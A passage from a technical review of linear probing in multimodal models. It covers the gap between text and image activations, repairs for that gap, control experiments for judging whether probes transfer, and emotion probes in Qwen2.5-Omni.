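The worked example breaks both assumptions. The gap is (3, 3) for threatening inputs and (3, −3) for harmless ones, so it isn't constant, and the average gap lies along the text probe's direction. CLIP comes much closer to meeting both assumptions. On COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, the gap for a typical object class had a cosine of 0.94 with the average gap, though the cosine was only 0.70 for individual image-caption pairs. The cosine between the gap and the variation within a modality averaged 0.00, with a standard deviation of 0.06.

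Zhang and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on CLIP's final embeddings and tested transfer both from images to text and from text to images. For COCO, the classifier predicts which of 80 objects are present. The metric is macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each object and averages the results over objects. A random classifier gets about 4%. For ImageNet, the classifier predicts one of 1,000 classes, and the texts are 80 prompt templates filled with the class names.

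| Task and score | Trained on | Tested on images | Tested on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, macro F1 | Images | 67.9% | 54.3% (61.7% after centring) |
| COCO, macro F1 | Text | 48.3% (47.7% after centring) | 66.3% |
| ImageNet, accuracy | Images | 70.9% | 85.2% (87.5% after centring) |
| ImageNet, accuracy | Text | 49.5% (50.5% after centring) | 99.7% |

All four transfer scores are far above chance. Centring would make no difference if the assumptions held exactly, but it raised the COCO image classifier's score on captions by more than 7 points. When the caption classifier was applied to images, centring lowered macro F1 slightly but raised micro F1 from 53.2% to 57.8%. Micro F1 pools all the decisions, so it gives more weight to common objects. The theory seems to be a good approximation, but centring doesn't remove all of the performance loss from transfer.

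The image classifier for ImageNet did better on text than on images because each text contains the name of its class, which makes the texts very easy to tell apart. The text classifier got only about half of the images right, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the lack of variety in the template texts. They also report that the COCO image classifier made the same decisions on images and captions 96.4% of the time, but a random classifier scored 86.4% because most of the 80 objects are absent from any given photograph.

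These experiments used the final embeddings of a model trained to match images with captions, and the concepts were visible objects. In a model like Gemma 3, no loss compares photographs with captions directly, but the gap may have a similar form. *When Is Rank-1 Enough?* (2026) describes the main difference between image and text activations in such models as a shift by one vector. It estimates the shift at each layer by averaging the difference between text and image activations over a small set of loosely matched pairs.

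### Repairs, and what they leave to claim

Repairs can correct a failed transfer, but each one learns something from the target modality. The more a repair learns, the weaker the result is as evidence of a shared representation. The table ranks five options for applying the worked example's text probe to photographs by how much each one learns.

| Repair | What it learns from images | Text probe's accuracy on photographs | What success supports |
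|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 51% | The same direction and cut-off work in both modalities |
| Subtracting the image mean | The average of unlabelled images | 84% | The same direction works, apart from an offset |
| Whitening | The mean, variances and correlations of unlabelled images | 62% | The same direction works once each modality has its own rescaling |
| Map fitted on paired examples | How images vary with their captions | 99.9% | Images contain information that linearly predicts the text concept |
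| Map fitted on labelled concepts | Average activations for known concepts | Up to 99.9% if the fit includes threat | The modalities arrange concepts similarly, if the fit excludes threat |

Subtracting each modality's mean, or centring, is a modest correction. *TextME* (2026) estimates the means from unpaired samples, so the correction uses no information about which photograph goes with which sentence. For a probe with two classes, centring can't affect the AUC, because it subtracts the same number from every score. A high AUC without centring is therefore already evidence of a shared direction. With several classes, the offset can differ between classes and change which one gets the highest score, so centring may matter more.

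The mean also depends on how common the concept is. If 90% of the photographs in the example were threatening, their average would be (3.8, 2.4) instead of (3, 0). After subtraction, the text probe would detect only 58% of the threatening photographs, though its AUC would still be 0.92. Subtracting an unlabelled mean is safe only if the classes have similar proportions in both modalities, or if the researcher estimates the mean from neutral inputs.

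Whitening also removes differences in scale and correlation, but it can reduce accuracy, as it does here. The image data vary most along (1, 3) because threatening and harmless photographs differ along that line. Without labels, whitening cannot separate this useful variation from noise. It shrinks the class averages from ±(1, 3) to about ±(0.30, 0.90), while the noise in the first number only falls from 1 to 0.95, so the text probe's accuracy drops from 84% to Φ(0.30/0.95) = 62%. Whitening with the variation inside each class would avoid this, but it requires labels. Even where whitening helps, the probe no longer uses the same direction in the original activations, because each modality has been rescaled differently.

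A map fitted on pairs learns far more. Suppose a researcher has thousands of photographs, each paired with a sentence that shares its class but nothing else. The least-squares map from photographs to sentences then projects each photograph onto (1, 3), because that best predicts the sentence. The text probe now scores 99.9% on photographs, as well as a probe trained on photographs and far better than it does on sentences. The pairs contained the same information as threat labels, though nobody supplied any. The two original directions still have a cosine of only 0.32, so the high score isn't evidence that they were the same.

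*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) proves that an exact linear map between text and image representations exists if and only if every linear relation among the concept vectors in one modality also holds in the other. If the text vector for "zebra" equals "horse" plus "stripes", the image vectors must add up in the same way. The paper then argues that real representations violate this condition. On 15,455 analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman", text models ranked the right concept among the top ten more than 75% of the time, and vision models less than 45%. In COCO, two street scenes had a cosine similarity of 0.96 between their images but 0.44 between their captions, while two bird pictures had −0.06 between their images and 0.97 between their captions.

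Gideoni and colleagues conclude that text and images cannot be linearly aligned at any scale. That seems too strong. The theorem is about exact relations, whereas analogies hold only approximately even in text. Many of the analogies also involve countries and cities, which are hard to photograph, and most of the models were trained separately on text or images. A single probe needs only one direction to carry over. But they also report that a vision-language model can fail to recognise a concept that both of its components represent if the concept is missing from the paired training data. A map fitted on ordinary captioned photographs may therefore work poorly for threats, which such collections rarely show.

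By the same theorem, a perfect fit on a few labelled concepts is not evidence that two modalities represent them similarly. Six emotion vectors in a space of 2,560 dimensions are almost always linearly independent, so the theorem's condition holds trivially and some map sends the six image averages exactly to the six text averages, whatever the vectors represent. A researcher therefore has to leave a whole concept out of the fit, for example by fitting the map on joy, anger, sadness, disgust and surprise, then testing whether a text probe for fear works on images. If it does, the two modalities probably arrange emotions in a similar way, even if they use different directions for them.

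### Shared features and single-modality features

In 2025 the evidence from CLIP and its relatives seemed to count against shared representations. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained sparse autoencoders on 600,000 embeddings from each of four models: CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. For every feature they computed a modality score:

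modality score = average activation on images / (average on images + average on text)

A score near 1 means that the feature responds almost only to images, a score near 0 almost only to text, and a score near 0.5 to both. Most features scored close to 0 or 1. When features were weighted by how strongly they were active, nearly all the weight fell on features specific to one modality.

A probe could still transfer. Papadimitriou and colleagues also used each feature's direction as a classifier to separate images from text, and many directions performed close to chance. They attribute this to the autoencoder's selection step, which sets all but the highest scores for each input to zero. Suppose, for simplicity, that a "dog" feature is active only when its score is above 1. Images of dogs score 1.4 and other images 0.9, while captions about dogs score 0.8 and other captions 0.3. The direction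 separates dogs from everything else equally well in both modalities, but the feature is active only for images. This is another form of the cut-off problem from the worked example, and a linear probe evaluated by AUC would avoid it.

But the strongest features often distinguished images from text well, so the selection step can't be the full explanation. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, argue that the training method matters too. They added a small term to the autoencoder's loss that rewards similar features for an image and its caption. In six models, the features active in both modalities then accounted for all of the alignment between images and text, while the single-modality features accounted for the gap. Removing the single-modality features closed the gap without hurting performance. A shift of the mean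 explained most, but not all, of the gap.

The extra term might create the shared features it is meant to find, so Dhimoïla and colleagues tested it on artificial data with known answers. When the shared features were identical across modalities, the standard autoencoder recovered their usage with a matching accuracy of only 0.29, compared with 0.52 for the new one. When they weren't identical, both reached about 0.82, so the extra term didn't seem to invent shared features. But 0.52 is far from full recovery, and real embeddings may be less tidy than the artificial ones. The safest conclusion is that the earlier result depended partly on the choice of autoencoder.

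The share of units that count as cross-modal also depends on which units are measured. In *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) sorted CLIP's own embedding dimensions, rather than autoencoder features, by how strongly images and text activate them. They classed 82% as cross-modal. This figure is high partly because they counted every dimension within one standard deviation of the average as cross-modal, a range that contains about 68% of a normal distribution. In their ablation experiment on a larger CLIP model, only 44 of 1,024 dimensions were cross-modal. A dimension can also be equally active for images and text while encoding something different in each. Counts of shared units are therefore a poor guide to whether a particular concept probe will transfer.

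### How early text and images align

Models like Gemma 3 also raise the question of which layers to try. In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) used the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to challenge the prevailing view that text and images align only in the middle and late layers. They took the activation of a word such as "Jupiter" at a given layer and subtracted the average over 100 other words. Starting from a plain grey picture, they then adjusted the pixels until the image's activation at the same layer, minus that of the grey picture, pointed in the same direction. They asked GPT-5, which had played no part in the optimisation, what the resulting picture showed.

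If text and images used unrelated directions, the result should look like noise. At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised about half of the animals and activities and 70% of the seasons. For emotions, the rate was between 30% and 60% in the early layers, although there were only five emotions. It recognised almost no famous people or nationalities. These rates depend on a hint about the category ("What animal is in the image if you had to guess?"). Without the hint, GPT-5 reliably recognised only the animals.

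Wybitul and colleagues treat these rates as a lower bound, because the search can fail even when an aligned image exists. But a successful search is also limited evidence, because it finds one picture with the right activation and doesn't show that ordinary photographs have it too. They checked this with 100 photographs of apples and 100 of oranges. In layers 1–15 and 22–34, the vector for each word was more similar to photographs of that fruit than to photographs of the other. Some of the synthetic pictures contained the written word instead of the object, so part of the alignment is between text and pictures of text. A threat probe with this kind of alignment would respond to a sign with the word "danger" on it as well as to a snarling dog.

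In *Process then Retrieve* (2026), Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues studied PaliGemma, an 18-layer model, and concluded that it integrates images with text only in its last layers. When they copied image activations from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17, the model's output hardly changed (a KL divergence of 0.20, where 0 means identical predictions). Doing the same with text activations changed it greatly (34.23). They also found that the last token's attention to each image token stayed low until late in the network.

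The study is small, with 100 to 200 images and mostly a single question about the number of objects. Its attention figures are also easy to misread, because PaliGemma uses 1,024 image tokens, so an average attention of 0.0005 per token adds up to about half of the total. The copying result is ambiguous, since the output would also stay the same if the late layers made little use of the image positions. The two papers also measure different things. Image activations can point in the same direction as text activations at layer 1 even if the text positions have taken up no information from the image. Harwath and colleagues' finding that sound stays largely separate in the early layers of Gemma 4 is consistent with this.

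Early layers are therefore worth including in a transfer test, while the middle layers may transfer poorly. In Gemma 3, the rate at which GPT-5 recognised the synthetic images fell sharply at layers 15 and 20 and only partly recovered in later layers. In roughly the same layers, the word vectors for both fruits were more similar to white noise than to any photographs. InternVL 3, a comparable model with 8 billion parameters, showed no such drop, and the cause remains unclear. Sentiment probes on text usually do best in the middle layers, so a researcher who picks a layer using text alone could choose one of the worst for transfer to images. It is better to compute the transfer matrix at several depths before choosing a layer.

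## Controls for probe and transfer scores

If a threat probe trained on sentences reaches an AUC of 0.85 on photographs, the model may represent danger the same way in both modalities, but the score could also have less interesting explanations. Researchers can test each of these with a control, which is only worth running if some result would change their minds.

| Rival explanation | Control | Result that favours the rival |
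|---|---|---|
| The probe could learn almost any labels | Train the same probe on random labels that follow a pattern | It does nearly as well on them |
| The architecture alone separates the inputs | Repeat the analysis on an untrained model | The score barely falls |
| The probe detects an object, word, face, voice or style | Matched pairs, grouped splits, several sources | The probe orders the pairs at chance, or fails on new objects or sources |
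| The model reads words inside the picture | Remove the words, or add misleading ones | The score follows the words |
| The probe detects contents that a plain description would mention | Apply the text probe to neutral captions | Captions predict the labels as well as pictures do |
| A low transfer score comes from a change of dataset | Test on a second dataset in the training modality | The score falls just as far |
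| The score is luck | Repeat everything with shuffled labels | Shuffled runs often match the real score |

### Probe capacity

Bollepally and colleagues ran a shuffled-label test, which can reveal a leak between the training and test sets. But shuffled labels contain no pattern, so the test can't show how easily the probe would learn an arbitrary rule.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built a random task that does contain a pattern. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech. The real task was to give each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word and used it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might count as an adverb throughout. Most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences. A probe can therefore do well by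 recognising the word and recalling its tag. They define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units left accuracy on the real tags almost unchanged and raised selectivity to 16.6 points. Dropout, the most popular way to limit such probes, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

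Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself.

A control task for photographs has to assign random labels to a feature that recurs, such as the main object, because individual photographs don't recur as words do. For example, a researcher could randomly label all knives positive and all stoves negative, then test the probe on new photographs of the same objects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this method to steps in a model's reasoning, where the recurring feature is a step's position in the chain. It also shuffles the real labels within each position. For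 photographs, this would mean shuffling the threat labels among the knives, among the dogs, and so on. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can learn only which objects tend to be dangerous, so the real probe's lead over it measures what the real probe detects beyond the object. For the reasoning steps, this lead was positive in all 50 probes and averaged 0.28 AUC in one model and 0.26 in another.

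Control tasks remain standard, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends them as a baseline. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects, however, that the random tags don't resemble language. Under them, a word like "love" is always a noun or always a verb, so the best strategy is simply to memorise the tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.5% on the control task, only 19.8 points below its real score. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments pointed to the opposite conclusion. A high control score may mean that the probe memorises well or that the activations make the word easy to identify, so low selectivity is a reason for caution but doesn't refute the probe's result.

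Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure instead how hard it is to learn the labels from the activations. Imagine sending the labels to someone who already has the activations. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label costs −log₂ p bits. In their online version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block costs as much as blind guessing. Both sides then train a probe on it and use the probe to encode the next block, retraining on everything sent so far before each new block. The total is

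L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their activations)

where K is the number of classes, t₁ the number of labels in the first block, and pᵢ the probe trained on the first i blocks.

Encoding the labels of 1,000 photographs, half of them threatening, takes 1,000 bits without a probe, or one bit per label. If the first 100 labels are encoded this way, a probe trained on them can be used to encode the rest. If that probe assigns a probability of 0.9 to each correct label, the remaining labels need 900 × 0.152 = 137 bits, for a total of 237. If it assigns only 0.6, the total is 763. Two concepts could differ this much even if probes trained on all 1,000 photographs detected both equally well.

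On ELMo's word embeddings, a large probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, at 96.3% against 93.7%. Code length distinguished them correctly, at 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Code length was also more stable than accuracy. When Voita and Titov ranked ELMo's two upper layers by accuracy, the order depended on the random seed, but ranking them by code length always put the same layer first. However, a short code doesn't rule out a shortcut, because if every threatening sentence contains "knife", the labels take very few bits to send.

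### Untrained models

A probe can easily read some information from a network's activations even when the weights are random, as Alain and Bengio saw in their digit network. To measure how much, the researcher creates an untrained baseline by keeping the architecture, replacing the learned weights with random ones, and fitting a new probe.

Voita and Titov randomized ELMo's layers but kept its trained word embeddings. On a second part-of-speech dataset, accuracy was 91.3% on the embeddings, 95.7% on the first random layer and 97.8% on the first trained layer. Random mixing of neighbouring words therefore accounted for about two thirds of the trained layer's improvement over the embeddings. Code length gave a similar result here. It fell from 462 to 294 kilobits with random layers and to 192 with trained ones, so the random layers accounted for 62% of the saving.

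In a model like Gemma 3, the researcher has to decide which part to randomise. If the vision encoder is trained and the language model is random, anything the image probe still detects comes from the encoder. A random language model has also learned nothing about how pictures relate to words, so if a text probe still transfers to images, the cause must be the word embeddings and projected image vectors, or the stimuli.

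Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, used this baseline with vision-language models. They wrote short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums, gave the models the code without the picture, and trained probes to predict how many of each shape the code would draw. These probes clearly beat probes fitted to a randomly initialised decoder, but probes on the text-only models from which the vision-language models had been built did about equally well. With only the random baseline, readers might have concluded that training on images had taught the models to picture the shapes. Comparing a multimodal threat probe with one trained on the text-only model it was built from would similarly show whether multimodal training made threat any easier to detect in sentences.

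### Objects, words, faces and voices

Cues that both modalities share can inflate a transfer score, while cues that exist in only one usually don't help a probe transfer. If most of the threatening sentences mention knives and most of the threatening photographs show them, a probe that only detects knives will transfer very well. So will one that detects night scenes or general unpleasantness, if those are also common in both sets of threatening examples.

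Matched pairs test whether a threat probe detects more than objects such as knives by keeping the object the same and changing the danger. In one pair of sentences, a woman holds a knife either to a man's throat or to a loaf of bread. A pair of photographs could show the same dog snarling and yawning. The score is the share of pairs in which the probe gives the threatening member the higher value. A probe that only detects knives should score no better than chance, which is 50%.

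*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) describes pairs like these for moral judgements, with the same morally loaded verb in both halves. The matching wasn't perfect, since a classifier that saw only individual words still scored 0.63. Probes on hidden activations scored 0.20 to 0.28 above the word-based baseline for each type of sentence. It helps to measure how well the cues still predict the label after matching, because matching usually doesn't remove them completely.

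In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025) paired harmful claims about social groups with their negations, then replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". A probe that reacts only to an extra token would treat "not" and "ttt" alike. In models that had consistently separated harmful claims from safe ones, the replacement worsened the scores, so the meaning of "not" seems to have mattered. An equivalent control for images would replace the gun in someone's hand with a meaningless shape of the same size and colour.

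A grouped split is another check for the same problem. The researcher leaves all knives, in text and images, out of the training set and then tests the probe on them. All pictures of one person go into the same set, as do all recordings of one speaker. Otherwise the probe may do well by recognising a face or voice from the training set. Near-duplicates, such as neighbouring video frames, cropped copies and paraphrases, also belong together. In a cross-modal study, so do a photograph and its caption. If the caption is in the training set and the photograph is in the test set, the probe has already been trained on the label for that scene. An AUC that drops from 0.85 to nearly 0.5 under a grouped split would suggest that the probe had learned particular objects or scenes.

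*Structured but Silent* (2026) probes Llama 3.1 8B for the capabilities that a user's request calls for, and shows how far misleading wording can lower a score. On ordinary requests, the probe classified 94.0% correctly and a word-count classifier 83.3%. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probe's accuracy fell to 60.5% and the word-count classifier's to 38.6%. The probe had clearly picked up more than the words, but misleading wording still cut its accuracy by about a third.

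Another useful control is to predict the labels from the cues alone. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) includes checks on text length and simple word features. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which tracks how word categories develop during training, has a baseline that uses only features such as a token's frequency, length and capitalisation. For photographs, the cues could include brightness, resolution, the number of faces and the source. If these features alone reach an AUC of 0.80, a threat probe's AUC of 0.85 is much less impressive.

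If all the threatening photographs come from a news archive and all the harmless ones from an image generator, no split of the data can separate threat from style. Each source has to supply both classes, and each modality needs at least two sources so that a probe trained on one source can be tested on another. Xing and colleagues found a disagreement between two collections of faces, which is a good reason not to rely on a single collection.

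A probe may also transfer between sentences and photographs because they share the same answer to the prompt. *Shared Numerosity Representations Across Formats and Tasks Revealed with 7 Tesla fMRI*, a brain-imaging study of number, treats transfer as evidence of a shared code only if nothing else, such as choosing the same response, could explain it. If the prompt is "Is this dangerous?", the last token's activations may encode "yes" for both a sentence and a photograph, and a probe could transfer by reading that answer. Leaving out the question avoids this, as does reversing the answer labels, with "A" for danger in sentences and "B" for danger in photographs.

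### Words inside the picture

Many pictures contain writing, such as road signs, headlines or subtitles. A model that can read may detect danger in a photograph from the words on a warning sign, in which case the image test partly repeats the text test.

In *Emergence of Text Semantics in CLIP Image Encoders*, Vennam, Singh and colleagues show how well this can work. They rendered film-review sentences as images in 12 fonts, ran them through the image encoders of two CLIP-type models, trained a linear sentiment probe for each font, and tested every probe on every font. The scores below are F1 scores on SST-2 for one of the models, OpenClip. Roboto is a plain print font, Cedarville imitates handwriting, and Grey Qo is the font on which probes generally scored lowest. In the ROT9 condition, every letter moves nine places along the alphabet, which makes the text meaningless but keeps repeated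 words recognisable.

| Trained on | Tested on Roboto | Tested on Cedarville | Tested on Grey Qo | Tested on ROT9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roboto | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Cedarville | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Grey Qo | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| ROT9 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Vennam and colleagues trained a probe on text in the Roboto font and found that it worked as well on imitation handwriting as on Roboto. When they jumbled the characters, a probe trained and tested on the jumbled text scored only 0.53. They conclude that the encoder's representation of the text's meaning mostly doesn't depend on the font.

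The image encoder seems to capture the meaning of individual words, at least. The ROT9 control shows that letter patterns without meaning aren't enough for the probe to succeed, but recognising "charming" as a positive word would be, and nothing in the experiment requires the encoder to understand the sentence. The probe transfers between forms of text, all received through the image encoder, so the experiment doesn't test visual affect. The sentiment label belongs to the sentence, and the picture shows only its letters, with no face, scene or colour to convey the feeling.

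A study of photographs can control for visible writing by using text-recognition software to find it, then either removing the writing or excluding those photographs. A stricter control adds misleading words, such as "danger" on a picture of a sleeping dog and "welcome" on one of a snarling dog. If the probe's scores follow the words, the original transfer came at least partly from the sentiment of writing in the photographs.

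### The caption baseline

Even when a picture contains no writing, a sentence may be able to convey most of its relevant information. To test this, someone writes a description of each photograph and runs the text probe on the description instead of the picture. The descriptions should mention objects, actions and positions but no judgements, because a phrase such as "a menacing dog" already states the concept the probe is meant to detect.

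If a probe trained on scenes from novels fails to detect danger in both photographs and plain captions, the switch from text to images may not be the cause of its failure on photographs. If it scores 0.85 on the captions but only 0.60 on the photographs, the captions contain enough information for the probe, but the image activations don't encode that information along the probe's direction.

Suppose images and their captions both score 0.85. Plain descriptions of the images' contents are then enough to explain the result, and there is no evidence that the probe detects anything specifically visual, such as a tense posture. But equal scores don't show that the model turns pictures into words internally. A good caption of a dangerous scene also conveys the danger, so a representation of threat shared between images and text would produce equal scores too.

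If the probe scores higher on the photographs than on the captions, it is using something the captions leave out, which could be threat but could equally be lighting or image quality. Richer captions would narrow the possibilities. A neater design uses photographs with identical captions but different labels. For example, "a dog with its mouth open" fits both a snarling dog and a yawning one. The caption baseline is then at chance by construction, so any success on the photographs must come from information missing from the captions.

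### Ordinary dataset shift

Probes also lose accuracy when moved from one dataset to another of the same modality, because topics, writing styles and labelling rules differ. A fair test of the effect of modality compares the loss across modalities with the loss within one. Wang and colleagues ran such a control for emotion with two more text datasets, ISEAR and DailyDialog.

Suppose a threat probe trained on sentences from novels scores 90% on new sentences from novels, 80% on news reports and 76% on photographs. Accuracy drops 14 points from novels to photographs, but it also drops 10 points from novels to news reports, where the modality stays the same. With 200 news reports and 200 photographs, the remaining 4-point difference has a standard error of about 4 points, so the change of modality may have had no effect. If the probe had scored 55% on photographs, dataset shift of the usual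 size would be a poor explanation for the drop.

The comparison depends on choosing a fair second dataset. Two collections of film reviews, for example, differ much less than a film review and a photograph of a street. A second dataset of news reports may also be inherently harder to classify, which the researcher can check by training a probe on it. The best design varies source and modality separately, so that the researcher can change either one alone or both together. It could use news stories and news photographs, along with scenes from novels and their illustrations.

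Drops in accuracy also aren't comparable when they start from different levels. If scores are normally distributed, a drop from 95% to 85% reflects more than twice the loss of class separation, measured in within-class standard deviations, as a drop from 70% to 60%. It is safer to compare AUCs or this measure of separation, and to centre every dataset, since means can shift between text collections too.

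### Chance levels, sampling error and layer choice

An accuracy of 60% with two classes and one of 40% with five are closer than they look. One common correction is

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

which gives 0.20 for the two-class probe and 0.25 for the five-class one. Unequal classes need care as well. If 90% of the photographs are harmless, a probe that always answers "harmless" is 90% accurate, while its AUC is 0.5.

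Small test sets make scores imprecise. The main dataset of Wang and colleagues has 25 inputs for each of five emotions in each modality, so a transfer test uses 125 inputs. A probe that had learned nothing would have an expected accuracy of 20%, with a standard error of 3.6 points, and would exceed 27% roughly 3% of the time. The uncertainty is larger if the inputs aren't independent. Two hundred frames from 20 videos are closer to 20 independent observations than to 200, so a confidence interval should come from resampling whole videos.

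A permutation test estimates luck more directly. The researcher shuffles the training labels, fits a new probe, applies it to the photographs with their true labels, and repeats this many times. The p-value is

(1 + number of shuffled runs that match or beat the real score) / (1 + number of shuffled runs)

With 20 shuffles it can't fall below 1/21, or about 0.048, as *Learning to Read Out* points out. With 1,000 it can reach 0.001.

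Refitting the probe matters for transfer because an arbitrary direction can score well on another modality. In the worked example from the previous section, the two classes of photographs lie so far apart that a random direction in the two-dimensional space has a 37% chance of classifying more than 90% of the centred photographs correctly. Such luck is much rarer with real activations, which have thousands of dimensions, but if a few directions contain most of the variation, a probe trained on random labels may well pick up one of them. The usual formula for sampling error doesn't account for this.

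Picking the best layer inflates transfer scores too, and there are more transfer scores to pick from than within-modality scores. Three modalities give six ordered pairs of training and target modalities, so a model with 28 layers has 168 transfer scores. A permutation test can account for this if the researcher repeats the choice of layer each time the labels are shuffled. A researcher who instead chooses the layer using separate labelled inputs from the target modality should report this.

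### Interpreting success and failure

Even with all these controls, a transfer score doesn't reliably show whether representations are shared or separate. *Generalization asymmetry in multivariate cross-classification* (van den Hurk and Op de Beeck, 2019) showed this with simulated brain scans. Each scan had 900 voxels (small volumes of brain tissue), of which 392 responded differently to two conditions. Two datasets had exactly the same pattern and differed only in noise. When one was very noisy and the other fairly clean, a classifier trained on the noisy data and tested on the clean data scored more than 10 points higher than one trained on the clean data and tested on the noisy data. Identical representations can therefore produce a weak transfer score in one direction, as the formula in the previous section also implies.

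In another simulation, the informative voxels of one dataset were a subset of the other's. Transfer was better from the dataset with fewer informative voxels to the one with more, even with equal noise. Neuroscientists had sometimes taken asymmetry as evidence for this kind of partial overlap, but van den Hurk and Op de Beeck argue that this inference is justified only if the noise levels are similar.

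Noise doesn't predict every asymmetry, though. In the font experiment, a probe trained on the hard-to-read Grey Qo should do better on Roboto than a probe trained on Roboto does on Grey Qo. Across the four combinations of two models and two review datasets, it did better in one, worse in two, and equally well in one. This may be because a probe trained on weak signals learns a poor direction.

Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck recommend reporting transfer scores in both directions and basing the conclusion on the better one. That is reasonable for testing whether anything at all carries over, provided that the significance test allows for picking the better of two scores. It doesn't help with confounds, because a shared cue raises the better score too.

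Good transfer can overstate how much two representations share. In *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests*, Soto and Narasiwodeyar tested a brain area where the coding of orientation is known to depend on position, and vice versa. Transfer tests nevertheless suggested that each was largely independent of the other. One reason is that a voxel averages over many neurons, which hides differences between them. This is less of a concern in models, because researchers can read their activations directly, but a transfer score above chance still shows only that the two representations share something. Soto and Narasiwodeyar therefore add a test of the opposite extreme, that nothing changes between contexts. If the data rule out both extremes, they call the result inconclusive. With large datasets, that will probably be the usual outcome for text and images, so it is more useful to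 measure how much the two representations share.

Sandhaeger and Siegel (2023), in *Testing the generalization of neural representations*, provide a way to measure this. Let a be the difference between the class averages in text and b the difference in images, both in units of noise. The separation within each modality is a · a or b · b, and the transfer between them is a · b. If the directions are identical, the transfer equals the geometric mean of the two separations, so a natural measure is

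relative transfer = (a · b) / √((a · a)(b · b))

which is the cosine between the two directions. In the earlier worked example, a = (2, 0) and b = (2, 6). The transfer is 4, against an expected √(4 × 40) = 12.6 for identical directions, so the ratio is 0.32. A common shortcut compares the transfer with the smaller of the two separations. That is also 4, so the shortcut would miss the difference completely.

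With real data, the estimates have to use separate halves of the inputs, because noise would otherwise inflate the separations. The method doesn't work for classification accuracy, because accuracy levels off near 100%. A transfer score well below the expected value shows that the directions differ, but a score close to it doesn't show that they are the same, because the dataset may have been too small to reveal the difference.

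## Sentiment and emotion across text, images and sound

Three studies from August and September 2026 looked for emotion in the activations of models that handle different modalities. Wang and colleagues transferred linear probes between text, images and audio inside one model. Xing and colleagues compared the vectors that represent an emotion in text with those for the same emotion in images. *Nine Emotion Centroids* reports that a sentiment classifier trained on text also works on images, sounds and brain recordings. The studies make similar-sounding claims from very different experiments, and the text-trained classifier's scores barely depend on text.

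### Five emotions in Qwen2.5-Omni

Wang and colleagues put together 375 stimuli: 25 texts, 25 recordings and 25 pictures for each of anger, calm, fear, joy and sadness. They ran each one through Qwen2.5-Omni, averaged the residual stream over tokens at every layer, and trained a linear probe on one modality at a time.

Before fitting a probe, the researchers whitened the activations of its training modality. In the raw activations, one or two directions of very large variance dominate all the class averages. Assigning each input to the nearest class average was correct only 24% to 40% of the time before whitening, and more than 90% of the time after it. This improvement is only meaningful on held-out data, because when there are fewer inputs than dimensions, whitening makes all the training points equally distant from one another. Each point is then closest to the average of its own class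 because that average includes it, even if the labels are random. The paper reports accuracy from five-fold cross-validation, which avoids this problem as long as the whitening is computed separately for each fold.

The transfer tests applied the training modality's whitening, including its mean, to the target modality. Whitening followed by a linear probe is equivalent to a single linear probe on the original activations, so the transfer scores include no correction for the modality gap.

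Transfer beat the 20% chance level in all six directions. The article gives figures for the two directions with text as the target, where transfer was strongest. It reached 55.8% from audio to text and 56.8% from images to text, or about 70 and 71 of the 125 texts. Each score has a standard error of about 4.4 points, so there is no real difference between them, but both are far above chance.

Averaged over these two directions, transfer rose with depth and peaked at the last of the model's 28 layers, although it had reached 95% of that peak by layer 20. The scores were ten standard errors above chance, which picking the best of 28 layers can't explain. In the other two models the team examined, the best layer for reading emotion was layer 25 of 32 in Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and layer 10 of 36 in MiniCPM-o, so a good layer in one omni-modal model may be a poor choice in another.

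Wang and colleagues also measured how much accuracy a probe loses when only the dataset changes. The loss was 16.49 points between two text collections, ISEAR (people's accounts of emotional experiences) and DailyDialog (conversations). They report an additional loss of 26.09 points from changing modality (p = 0.0001). If that is the difference between the two losses, the full cross-modal loss was about 43 points, and changing the text collection would account for nearly two fifths of it.

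They conclude that this rules out ordinary domain shift as the explanation, but it does so only for a shift about as large as the one between ISEAR and DailyDialog. The pictures and recordings may differ more from the texts than these two collections do from each other, for example in subject matter or in how clearly they express the emotion. The control also can't rule out cues that the modalities share, such as rain in both the sad texts and the sad pictures.

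### Arousal loses its advantage

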